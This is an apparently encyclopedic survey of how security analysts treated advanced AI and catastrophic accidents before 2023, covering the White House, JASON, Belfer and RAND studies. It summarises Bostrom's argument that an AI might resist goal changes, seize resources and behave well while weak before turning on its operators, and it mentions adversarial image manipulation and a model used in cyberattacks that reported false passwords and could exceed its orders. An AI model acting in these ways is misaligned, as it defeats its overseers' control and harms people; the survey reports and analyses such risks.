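# Security studies that took transformative AI and catastrophic accidents seriously before 2023

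## How security analysts wrote about advanced AI before 2023

Security analysts study war, deterrence, espionage and the balance of power between states. Many of them turned to artificial intelligence (AI) in the mid-2010s, because machine learning had made computers much better at recognising images and speech and at playing games such as Go. Most of their work concerned systems that armed forces already had or could expect soon, such as drones, target recognition and cyber defence. People were also discussing the more drastic idea that machines might one day outthink humans altogether, and that humanity might not survive.

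Before 2023, security analysts usually mentioned general AI or superintelligence only to set it aside. Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017), a typical example, opens by stating that the idea "merits discussion" but remains "a relatively distant possibility". A month later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *The United States Can Be a World Leader in AI. Here's How* (2017), which describes such machines as "still far off" in its second sentence. Only a few security studies discussed the idea at greater length or treated catastrophic accidents with much simpler AI as a current problem.

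### Terms

*Narrow AI* does one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), called "General AI" in some government documents, could do the full range of human intellectual work, so the same system might draft contracts and design bridges. Some writers define AGI as matching human ability, while the CNAS article defines it as exceeding human ability. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, such as doing physics better than any physicist and planning military campaigns better than any general staff.

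*Transformative AI* means any AI whose effects on society or military power would compare with those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. A collection of narrow systems that ran most of a country's factories and laboratories would qualify, even if none of them were AGI. Authors set the threshold differently. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which spread through whole economies, and explicitly not to a particular weapon such as a nuclear device.

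*Recursive improvement* is the use of AI to make better AI, so that each advance may help produce the next. In the simplest case, a program writes a better version of itself, which then writes a still better one. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, described the sequence that many experts expected. Small innovations would gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Machines past that line would begin to improve themselves, with human help or on their own, and this process would lead to superintelligence.

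*Loss of control* occurs when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it in time. The cause may be a simple fault or the system's own aims. An air-defence battery that mistakes an airliner for a missile and fires before its crew can react is out of control, even though it has no aims of its own. An *AI accident* is any unintended harm from an AI system, as opposed to misuse, and many accidents are far more ordinary than loss of control.

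*Adversarial manipulation* makes a machine-learning system fail by tampering with its training data or its inputs. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a panda. A neural network labelled it correctly with 57.7 percent confidence, but after researchers added a faint pattern, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern looks like random noise, but the researchers had calculated it to shift the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon" as directly as possible, with only a very small change to the image.

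### Bostrom's argument

When the later studies cite an argument that AI could cause human extinction, it is usually the one in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom did not claim that superintelligence was near. He argued that a machine about as capable as its designers could take over the work of improving itself, and that its abilities might then grow so fast that no rival could catch up. The first superintelligence would then have enough power to shape the world to fit its goals. Those goals might not match people's, since in Bostrom's view almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Very different final goals also lead to the same intermediate ones. A machine whose only purpose is to make paperclips has reason to keep itself running, to prevent people from changing its purpose, and to acquire matter and energy, including what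 people need to live, so it could kill everyone without any hostility. Testing might not expose the danger, because a system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak and act against its operators once it could defeat them.

### The White House and JASON reports

Two American government documents, published three months apart, show how official advisers handled such ideas at the time. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House's survey of AI, came out in October 2016 after five public workshops and 161 written submissions, and made 23 recommendations. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans in broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

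In the body of the report, the council's Committee on Technology said that General AI was at least decades away and that private-sector experts agreed. The committee acknowledged that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also noted the field's history of optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. By contrast, in a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, 80 percent of the AI researchers who replied expected human-level AI eventually, and half gave it at least an even chance by 2040. The committee considered such surveys useful, especially when repeated often enough to show changes in opinion, but called these predictions highly uncertain.

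The committee described the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent AI might build better systems, which would build better ones in turn, quickly leaving people behind. If nobody could understand or control these machines, and they controlled many critical systems, humans would lose control of their destiny at best and die out at worst. The committee remarked that this was an old story in science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently taken it up. It also presented the more hopeful view of many researchers, who expected AI to serve as a helper, trainer and teammate. It added in a footnote that it was far from certain that such explosive growth was likely "or even possible", and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after passing the human level.

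The committee concluded that distant worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but the committee thought it should not be the main driver of policy. Someone who thought that superintelligence called for an early measure that ordinary risks do not call for would have to reject this argument, whenever they expected superintelligence to arrive.

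The workshop organisers asked researchers how a government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some researchers would look for success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as doing all the routine housework a person does. Others would look for a single method that could do what had required several, or for the solution of a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The committee therefore recommended that a standing subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government follow them in other countries, and that industry give warning when one was close.

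The committee limited its discussion of safety to present-day machines. It took its examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for instance, might switch off its own vision. The committee wanted AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of AI safety engineering, like those for aircraft and power plants, and held that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it was safe and controllable. Its chapter on international security covers cyber defence and how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but does not discuss general AI.

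People who worried about superintelligence were nonetheless pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on that risk, had sent the White House its own submission. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the White House report "very promising" and approvingly quotes its line about research on longer-term capabilities.

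JASON, a scientific advisory panel, was tasked with reviewing AI research and what the Defense Department might do with it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The Pentagon asked specific questions about AGI, including whether the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way had occurred. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no," because progress, though enormous, came one domain at a time.

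The panel quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race and Elon Musk's description of AI as the biggest existential threat. It wrote that such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. The panel traced them to dire predictions about AGI, which it considered a small research area whose fame exceeded its results. It thought the techniques behind the AI boom at the time might affect AGI only modestly, and it saw a revolution in AI but no sign of one in AGI. In support, it cited a group of prominent AI researchers convened by Stanford University, who had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

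JASON also cited a 1997 *New York Times* article that predicted a computer's victory over a human Go champion would show AI becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, but the panel thought the victory involved no breakthrough in general cognition. AlphaGo combined neural networks with reinforcement learning and a massive search through possible moves. Deep Blue had likewise won at chess by very fast search.

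The panel made a similar distinction about military "autonomy", which can mean freedom of will, as in people or an AGI, or merely the ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated sensor readings. The Navy's experimental X-47B aircraft and the unmanned ship *Sea Hunter* were autonomous only in the second sense, and JASON did not consider them even a small step towards AGI. It concluded that AGI was at most a small part of what made AI relevant to defence, and advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest" and to spend more on AI that assists people.

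JASON was much more worried about ordinary failure. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, so no one can work out how it will respond to every possible input. JASON thought that mistakes like the one with the panda were probably intolerable in military systems. The Pentagon had also asked whether engineers could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted. JASON replied that the methods for doing so were "immature" and urged the department to help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline.

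MIRI (2017) contrasted JASON's dismissal of existential risk with a passage from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* for the same year. The Forum thought it prudent, perhaps even a moral duty, to consider how an AGI might improve itself into a superintelligence and how to avoid the worst outcomes.

### The studies that went further

The security studies that gave superintelligence or catastrophic accidents more room used quite different kinds of evidence:

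- In the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Harvard study of 2017, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan remarked that earlier government studies had looked mainly at the near term, and drew lessons from the history of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology.
- RAND, a research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy, published a study of AI and nuclear war in 2018 that drew on workshops with experts and on a targeting model.
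- Also in 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, published a research agenda by Allan Dafoe that worked by theory and by the listing of open questions.
- At CNAS, Paul Scharre in 2016 and Richard Danzig in 2018 applied what scholars knew about accidents in complex technology to autonomous weapons and other military systems.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published work on AI accidents from 2021 onwards, built on real incidents and invented scenarios.

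The following scale measures how far each study engaged with superintelligence, not how good the study was. It was created for this reference, and none of the authors used it.

1. Naming: the study mentions superintelligence, if only to dismiss it.
2. Accepting: the authors grant that it is possible.
3. Analysing: they work out how it might arise or what it would do.
4. Recommending: they base at least one recommendation on it.

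Discussing AGI alone does not count as discussing superintelligence, because AGI matches human ability while superintelligence far exceeds it. The scale does not measure how sound a study's arguments are, and a study that barely mentions superintelligence may contain excellent work on accidents.

The White House report belongs at "accepting". The National Science and Technology Council named superintelligence, granted that it might someday become possible and sketched the intelligence explosion in a few sentences. It did not ask how likely each step was or what might interrupt it. The council's advice to fund research on longer-term capabilities is a weak argument for a higher rating, because that advice does not depend on superintelligence. The council said its near-term policies would be almost the same if the fears were unfounded, and the milestones it wanted officials to watch were steps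 toward General AI.

JASON's report does not reach "naming". The word superintelligence does not appear in its introduction, which discusses Hawking and Musk, or in its findings, recommendations or answers to the Pentagon. The panel did address AGI, and recommended spending little on it given the state of the field.

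## Historical comparison: the Belfer Center study of 2017

In July 2017, six months after JASON's report, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. JASON had examined how neural networks and game-playing programs worked, and had seen no path from them to AGI. Allen and Chan instead asked how the American government had coped with four earlier technologies that changed warfare, and whether AI would be easier or harder to handle.

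The two reports also differed on recent progress. JASON had played down AlphaGo's victory at Go, whereas Allen and Chan stressed that AI had advanced much faster than people had expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top professional, but AlphaGo did it in two. JASON may well have been right about how AlphaGo worked, but a defence ministry that plans over decades also needs to know when a capability will arrive, and experts had badly misjudged that.

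### What the study expected of AI

Allen and Chan's central claim was that future progress could make AI a transformative technology for national security, "on a par with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers, and biotech". All of these except nuclear weapons have large civilian industries. By "transformative", Allen and Chan meant that each technology had significantly changed the strategy, organisation, priorities and budgets of the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. They argued that AI would have at least as much impact. Aircraft had this effect without being intelligent, so the claim could be true even if nobody ever built AGI.

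Allen and Chan expected AI to change the balance of military power partly by making existing capabilities cheap. A drone that can carry a parcel to a distant address can also carry a bomb there, so weak states and armed groups might acquire a kind of long-range precision strike that had belonged to rich countries. Intelligence analysts would have more sources than ever for finding the truth, but liars would also have better tools. Forged audio and video were getting better and cheaper, and the study warned that they would challenge the basis of trust in many institutions.

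The Belfer Center study said that the economic effects of AI might amount to a new industrial revolution. It quoted a prediction by Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, that a third of American men between 25 and 54 might be out of work by mid-century. It also compared a heavily automated economy to a country with the "resource curse". Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes and often neglect those citizens, and a government that lives on the output of machines might do the same.

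"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" argues that population would matter less for national power, so a small country with a significant edge in AI could become far more powerful than its size would suggest. That has not happened at the frontier so far. The most capable models have come from companies in the United States and China, two of the three most populous countries.

### Four technologies and three goals

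Allen and Chan chose four cases: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They described each technology on five dimensions: how much harm it could do, how much it cost, how much expertise it required, how far its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how hard it was to find out what others were doing with it. They then scored the American government's management of each technology against three goals: preserving the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful use and managing catastrophic risk. After drawing general lessons from the four histories, they rated AI on the same five dimensions and grouped their recommendations under the same three goals.

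For managing catastrophic risk, they gave aerospace a success and biotechnology a partial success. Nuclear weapons and cyber were partial failures.

A mixed mark for nuclear weapons is easy to understand. No country has used one in war since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them, other countries followed, and several accidents came close to setting one off. In cyber, engineers designed the early internet for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted each other, and governments and companies have been fixing the resulting security problems ever since. The history of biotechnology includes some unusual foresight. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and in 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty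 against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

The mark for aerospace makes sense if the catastrophes are crashes, since flying went from dangerous to one of the safest ways to travel. It is harder to defend if they include the bombing of cities in the Second World War. A single mark for "catastrophic risk" covers accidents, deliberate attacks and the spread of weapons to other countries, and a government can do well at one of these while failing at another.

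### AI as a potential worst case

Allen and Chan rated AI as follows.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | How much harm the technology could do | High |
| Cost | The money that someone needs to develop and use it | Varied, but potentially low |
| Complexity | The expertise that someone needs to develop and use it | Varied, but potentially low |
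| Dual use | How far military and civilian uses overlap | High |
| Difficulty of espionage and monitoring | How hard it is to learn what others are doing | High |

The ratings for cost and complexity are mixed because inventing an AI method is much harder than using it. Large companies were already spending billions of dollars a year on AI, and only elite researchers were likely to make breakthroughs. But AI is mostly software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, and researchers in 2017 published most of their work openly. A capable computer science student could often apply a new method within days. The rating for dual use is high because armed forces and companies wanted the same engineers and computers. This overlap also makes monitoring difficult, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a building full of processors is being used for civilian or military work.

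None of the earlier technologies was so difficult to manage in every respect. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but making the enriched uranium or plutonium for one is expensive and requires plants that satellites and inspectors can often find. Malicious software is cheap and easy to hide, but it has never killed people on that scale. By the study's ratings, AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and as hard to contain as malicious software, so Allen and Chan called it a potential worst case.

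The word "potential" matters because several of the ratings could change. The cost of developing the most advanced models has risen steeply since 2017, and they now require very large data centres, which are hard to hide. For the few leading organisations, AI has therefore become more like nuclear technology than the study expected. But once someone releases a finished model for anyone to download, it is as easy to copy as any other file, and the original ratings fit it well.

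### Lessons from the four cases

One of the five lessons the study drew from this history was that radical technical change leads governments to consider radical policies. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its own bombs, while some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal. Allen and Chan expected governments to consider AI measures that might be just as extreme, and some governments to enact them.

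Another lesson was that countries can manage an arms race even when they cannot avoid it. The great powers agreed in 1899 to ban bombing from the air, yet bombed each other in the First World War. Allen and Chan thought AI would be as hard to resist as aircraft, and that preventing its wider military use was "likely impossible". They wanted governments to pursue the more modest goal of managing it safely and effectively.

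"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" also warned that a government has to promote commercial technology and restrain it at the same time. Its example was the Rolls-Royce Nene, a jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it for the MiG-15 fighter, which then fought British and American forces in Korea. With AI, the American government depended on an industry whose leading laboratories did not always want to work with it.

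Another lesson was that a country's interests change as a technology changes, and that the country can sometimes influence how the technology develops. The United States moved from developing biological weapons aggressively to restraint as they became cheaper and simpler, because that change would have helped weaker countries more. With stealth aircraft, by contrast, American investment in a difficult and costly technology produced a lasting lead. Allen and Chan therefore advised the government to consider how it might shape the cost, complexity and other properties of military AI. Their worst case is less fatalistic as a result, because policy could still alter the technology that the five ratings describe.

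#### Safety and formal organisations

Allen and Chan's findings on safety bear most directly on catastrophic accidents. In all four cases, officials had to trade safety against performance, and they responded better to some risks than to others. Safety improved when the government set up formal organisations to improve it and gave them adequate money, materials and talented people, along with enough authority to win fights inside the bureaucracy.

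The record of American nuclear weapons shows why authority matters. A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use and must never go off at any other time. These requirements conflict, because every lock or safety switch is one more part that could fail when the order comes. The officers who might have to use the weapons therefore had reason to resist safety devices that engineers wanted. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion, and a safety engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had kept it from exploding. Designers had much better safety devices by the 1970s, but older bombs without them stayed in service for many years.

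The Navy acted faster on submarines. In April 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 people on board. By the end of that year the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme covering everything that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it recover from flooding. Builders must document the materials and workmanship of each part, auditors check the records, and the Navy does not allow unrestricted diving until the submarine is certified. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

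This comparison supports the lesson but also reveals a difficulty in applying it to AI. The Navy built its safety organisation after a disaster that killed its own sailors. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, so the nuclear forces had no equivalent shock. If officials respond mainly to accidents that have already happened, they may become good at preventing the ordinary failures of AI and still be unprepared for a rare and much larger one, and if that failure caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. Allen and Chan partly addressed this by proposing that the government consider immediately creating safety organisations for both government and commercial AI.

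### The eleven recommendations

Allen and Chan made four recommendations for preserving American leadership:

1. The Defense Department should hold war games about AI, to identify innovations that could disrupt existing ways of fighting.
2. It should pay for varied, long-term strategic analyses of AI and its implications.
3. It should give priority to AI research that offers lasting advantages and reduces key risks.
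4. The armed forces and intelligence agencies should invest heavily in "counter-AI", which means ways to defeat an opponent's AI and to protect one's own.

Three more were meant to support peaceful use:

5. The government should give more money for basic AI research to four funders: the military research agency DARPA, IARPA itself, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.
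6. The Defense Department should publish a request for information on dual-use AI, a formal notice that asks companies and researchers what they can offer.
7. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies, should get more resources for bringing those agencies and the AI industry together.

The last four concerned catastrophic risk:

8. The National Security Council and the State Department should study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty.
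9. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should establish organisations dedicated to AI safety.
10. DARPA should fund research on fail-safe AI, which does as little damage as possible when it goes wrong, and on the trade-off between safety and performance.
11. The National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, NIST, should look for technical ways to counter AI-enabled forgery.

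Recommendation 8 was to look for particular uses of AI that countries might agree to restrict, as they had with biological weapons. This is consistent with the warning that bans are unrealistic, which was about banning AI from national security altogether. The Soviet programme shows that such agreements are weak when a violation is easy to hide, and the study rated AI as very difficult to monitor. It is therefore understandable that Allen and Chan recommended studying possible treaties rather than proposing one.

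### AGI and superintelligence in the study

Five passages deal with AGI or superintelligence. Allen and Chan first put General AI "several decades away", much as the White House report had done, and most of their analysis concerns AI that falls short of it. Later they considered recursive improvement, which Bostrom had used to explain how a machine might outgrow human control. Allen and Chan used it instead to explain how one country might gain a lasting lead. If AI helps researchers build better AI, the country with the best systems would also improve them fastest.

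Allen and Chan made their strongest statement when rating AI's destructive potential, calling General AI, and superintelligence in particular, a "potentially existential threat" to humanity. They considered the hypotheses behind this claim speculative but plausible. Their view differed considerably from JASON's report for the same national security establishment, which had dismissed such claims. Their rating would have been high even without this threat, because they also expected AI to make autonomous weapons and espionage far more powerful.

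The study cited Bostrom again in its discussion of the radical policies that a radical technology might provoke. Finally, Recommendation 2 listed questions for the Defense Department's long-term analysts to study, including some about AGI.

This last passage is the only one that recommends action because of advanced AI, and the action is research. Even the four recommendations on catastrophic risk would make equal sense to someone who thought superintelligence impossible. Armed forces need fail-safe systems for ordinary drones, and forgery is possible without superintelligence. Dedicated safety organisations might eventually have worked on superintelligence, but the argument for them was based on bombs, aircraft and computer networks.

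On the scale used here, the study therefore belongs at "accepting". Allen and Chan named superintelligence and granted that it might be possible and extremely dangerous. The passage on recursive improvement is the best argument for a rating of "analysing", because it describes a mechanism and its result. But the result that interested them was an advantage for one country, and they did not work out what a superintelligence would do or why its operators might be unable to stop it. The White House report has the same rating, but its committee did not want the danger to drive policy, whereas Allen and Chan counted it as evidence that AI might be the hardest case so far.

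### How much four cases can show

Allen and Chan chose four technologies that had already transformed warfare. This was a reasonable way to learn how governments respond to such technologies, but it cannot show that AI will be transformative too. To test that, they would also have needed technologies that experts expected to transform warfare but that changed little, such as the nuclear-powered bomber that the Air Force spent years on and never built. The claim that AI will transform warfare rests on the study's account of what AI could do, and the four histories are relevant only if a reader accepts that account.

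Four cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The study credited better safety to formal organisations with resources. Aviation had such organisations, but aircraft also crashed often enough for investigators to learn from the wrecks, and airlines lost customers when passengers were afraid. Any of these could explain why aerospace did well. With five dimensions, three goals and only four technologies, many explanations fit the same marks. All four histories are American, and the marks depend on two people's judgement.

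The comparison still has some use despite these weaknesses. The histories show that certain things can happen, such as a government neglecting a known danger for decades because the remedy might reduce performance. An official can check whether the same pressures exist in an AI programme without knowing how often they led to failure in the past. The comparison is much less useful for predicting whether efforts to manage AI will succeed, and least useful for superintelligence, because none of the four technologies had aims of its own or could take over the work of improving itself.

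### AI as an enabling technology

Less than a year later, the political scientist Michael Horowitz took a different view in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), arguing that AI is much more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. Unlike a missile, which exists to damage a target, an enabling technology has no single purpose and becomes part of many other things. AI can steer a vehicle, interpret images, or help a headquarters plan a battle. The same image-recognition methods can tag holiday photographs and search video from military drones. CNAS made the same comparison two months later and added that AI could disrupt the world economy on a scale comparable to past industrial revolutions.

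If Horowitz is right, a list of a technology's properties leaves out much of what determines its military effect. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world with battleships and at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. In his theory of "adoption capacity", Horowitz therefore considers how much money an innovation requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The study's dimensions cover money and technical expertise, but not whether a navy is willing to reorganise itself around a new kind of ship. Allen and Chan graded the American government's performance and said less about why two governments with the same technology might use it very differently.

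Horowitz also questioned how long a lead in AI would last. If commercial companies do most of the research and armed forces can use similar algorithms, the technology should spread quickly and the first country to use it would gain little. He repeated the point in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, where he expected such advantages to be limited in most areas because AI is a general-purpose technology. This counts against the scenario in which recursive improvement gives one country a lasting lead. But his 2018 article allowed that leads could last longer if the most important military uses came out of secret defence research, or if the necessary computing power became too expensive for all but the wealthiest companies and countries. The rising cost of advanced models has made the second exception more important than it seemed then. Horowitz also limited the article to narrow AI, because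 experts disagreed about whether AGI was fairly near or centuries away. He was therefore not discussing machines that could do the work of AI researchers, on which the lasting-lead scenario depends.

The objection that AI is an enabling technology weakens the rest of the study less. Allen and Chan compared AI with other technologies besides nuclear weapons. Computers, which underlie their cyber case, are as much an enabling technology as electricity is, and aircraft carry passengers as well as bombs. Their dual-use rating reflects AI's having both civilian and military uses, and they also compared AI to the industrial revolution when discussing economic power. A technology with many uses can still be dangerous. Chemistry, which is useful in almost every industry, has also produced nerve gas.

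Electricity would have been a valuable fifth case. It spread over decades through thousands of companies, and no government could have managed it with a single programme or treaty. *Engines of Power* (2023) argues that scholars often compare AI to electricity but have done little systematic research on what the comparison implies. Much of their work still treats AI as a fairly narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. The criticism applies to both sides of this dispute, since Horowitz drew many of his lessons from carriers and other specific military innovations.

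### The later dispute over the nuclear analogy

The comparison with nuclear weapons became far more popular after 2022. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists some of the proposals that followed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested one like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the Bulletin, the analogy offered only some lessons.

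*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, goes further and calls policy based on the analogy "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. It argues that the analogy makes people too hopeful about controlling the spread of models and draws attention to weapons at the expense of prosperity. Neither complaint fits the Belfer study very well. Allen and Chan had little hope of keeping AI out of armed forces, and they made peaceful use one of their three goals. They used nuclear history to find out how AI would differ, and concluded that it might be harder to control.

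The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes a middle position. It recommends Cold War debates about deterrence and limited war to people who study AI, as long as they read them critically. One limit of the analogy is what it calls threshold observability: rivals may not be able to see when one of them has reached an important new level. Seismic instruments in other countries record a nuclear test, but a company or an army that trains a much better model may give no comparable sign. This supports the Belfer Center study's high rating for the difficulty of monitoring. It also suggests that the steadying effect of nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI, because deterrence works best when each side knows roughly what the other has.

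*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that treating AI as if it had the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. This problem affects the Belfer study, in which Allen and Chan gave AI a single rating for destructive potential that covers better spying, autonomous weapons and the possible end of humanity. These dangers differ greatly in size, likelihood and timing. A reader who sees only "high" cannot tell how much of the rating depends on superintelligence, and two officials could agree on it while worrying about different things.

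### The forecast about cyberattacks

One of the study's predictions is specific enough to compare with later events. Allen and Chan wrote that operations by "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups, often working for a state, that break into a network and stay there for months, might one day be largely automated and easy to buy on the black market. In 2017 these operations required a team of experts who could find weaknesses, write software to exploit them and move through the network undetected.

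The part about automation has held up well. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

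Controlled tests provide similar evidence. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found that AI's ability to carry out cyber tasks by itself was growing quickly and had moved ahead of the earlier trend. However, test conditions are often simpler than a real network with people defending it. The part of the forecast about unskilled buyers obtaining the same capability on the black market remains less certain, because the tests do not establish it and the companies with the strongest models try to block such use.

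The prediction was about people who would use AI to attack others, but an automated attacker could also go beyond its orders. For example, if the quickest way for a model to break into one network is to tamper with software that many other organisations use, it might damage all of them without being told to. An organisation that automates its skilled hackers therefore also needs the fail-safe systems of Recommendation 10.

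## Expert workshops and a targeting model: RAND on AI and nuclear war, 2018

Nine months after Allen and Chan's broad study, Geist and Lohn (2018) examined one danger in much more detail. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, they considered how AI might make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040. Edward Geist, a historian of Russia by training, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer who later moved to CSET, both worked at RAND. They drew on three expert workshops and on two RAND colleagues' model of attacks on mobile missile launchers.

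In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lohn and Geist (2018) argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled the weapons. This was a greater concern to them than a machine deciding to start a war. The World Economic Forum (2018) introduced the RAND paper similarly, telling its readers to worry less about Hollywood's killer robots than about computers that might upset the rules of deterrence.

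### Strategic stability and second-strike forces

A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and the threat is credible only if enough of its weapons would survive the attack. The weapons it expects to survive are called *second-strike forces*. Missiles in underground silos used to be among them, but an enemy knows where the silos are, and modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy them. The major powers therefore keep many of their missiles on submarines, and Russia and China also keep some on large lorries that move around. These weapons survive because an enemy cannot find them, so anything that makes searching easier threatens them.

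*Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate or build up their arsenals. Geist and Lohn divided it into three parts. First-strike stability exists when no country can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability exists when leaders can get through a confrontation, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, without stumbling into war. Arms race stability exists when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit.

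A measure that improves one of these can damage another. A promise to retaliate massively and automatically is a good way to deter a surprise attack, but in a crisis it could turn a mistake into a war. In 1983, for instance, the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", that would have launched its surviving missiles automatically after an attack if the system could not reach the political leadership. It settled on a version called Perimetr, which passes launch authority to commanders in the field but still requires a person to decide.

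AI could upset this balance without making a nuclear war winnable, because it only has to create doubt about whether a country could retaliate. Geist and Lohn illustrated this with Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry an enormous thermonuclear warhead to the American coast. Communication under water is difficult, so the drone would have to find its own way past the defences. Russian television revealed it in 2015 by showing a supposedly secret briefing slide, and most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Western observers saw a doomsday weapon, but Russian leaders probably wanted the drone as a last resort, because they feared that American missile defences and precise weapons might one day leave them unable to retaliate.

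### The three workshops

RAND held the first workshop at its office in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017. Many of the 16 participants were RAND researchers who worked on nuclear weapons or AI. The organisers assumed that the politics of 2040 would be easier to predict than the technology, so they started from four political scenarios. In the first, Russia gained a large lead in nuclear arms over the United States by the early 2030s. In the second, China caught up with both. In the third, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw, and in the fourth, a collapsing North Korean government attacked South Korea, Japan and China. The participants worked out what forces each country would have and which uses of AI might interest it. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a standoff less stable, but they suggested that every destabilising technology has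 a stabilising counterpart.

The second workshop took place in San Francisco on 25 May with 19 participants. Seven gave their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. They included prominent AI researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, and nuclear weapons experts from the national laboratories. In small groups, they discussed whether AI could find and follow an enemy's second-strike forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group disagreed. Its members included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. This group thought that nearly all machine learning was open to adversarial manipulation, so a country could always hide its launchers by fooling the system looking for them. The nuclear specialists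 had more confidence in AI than the AI specialist did, although two small groups are too few to establish a pattern.

Participants at the same workshop discussed whether governments could control military AI as they had tried to control nuclear weapons. They seemed to agree that the two technologies were too different for the same laws and norms to work. Several AI researchers thought governments might be able to control AI through hardware, because only a few factories made the graphics processors that neural networks run on, but many of the others doubted it.

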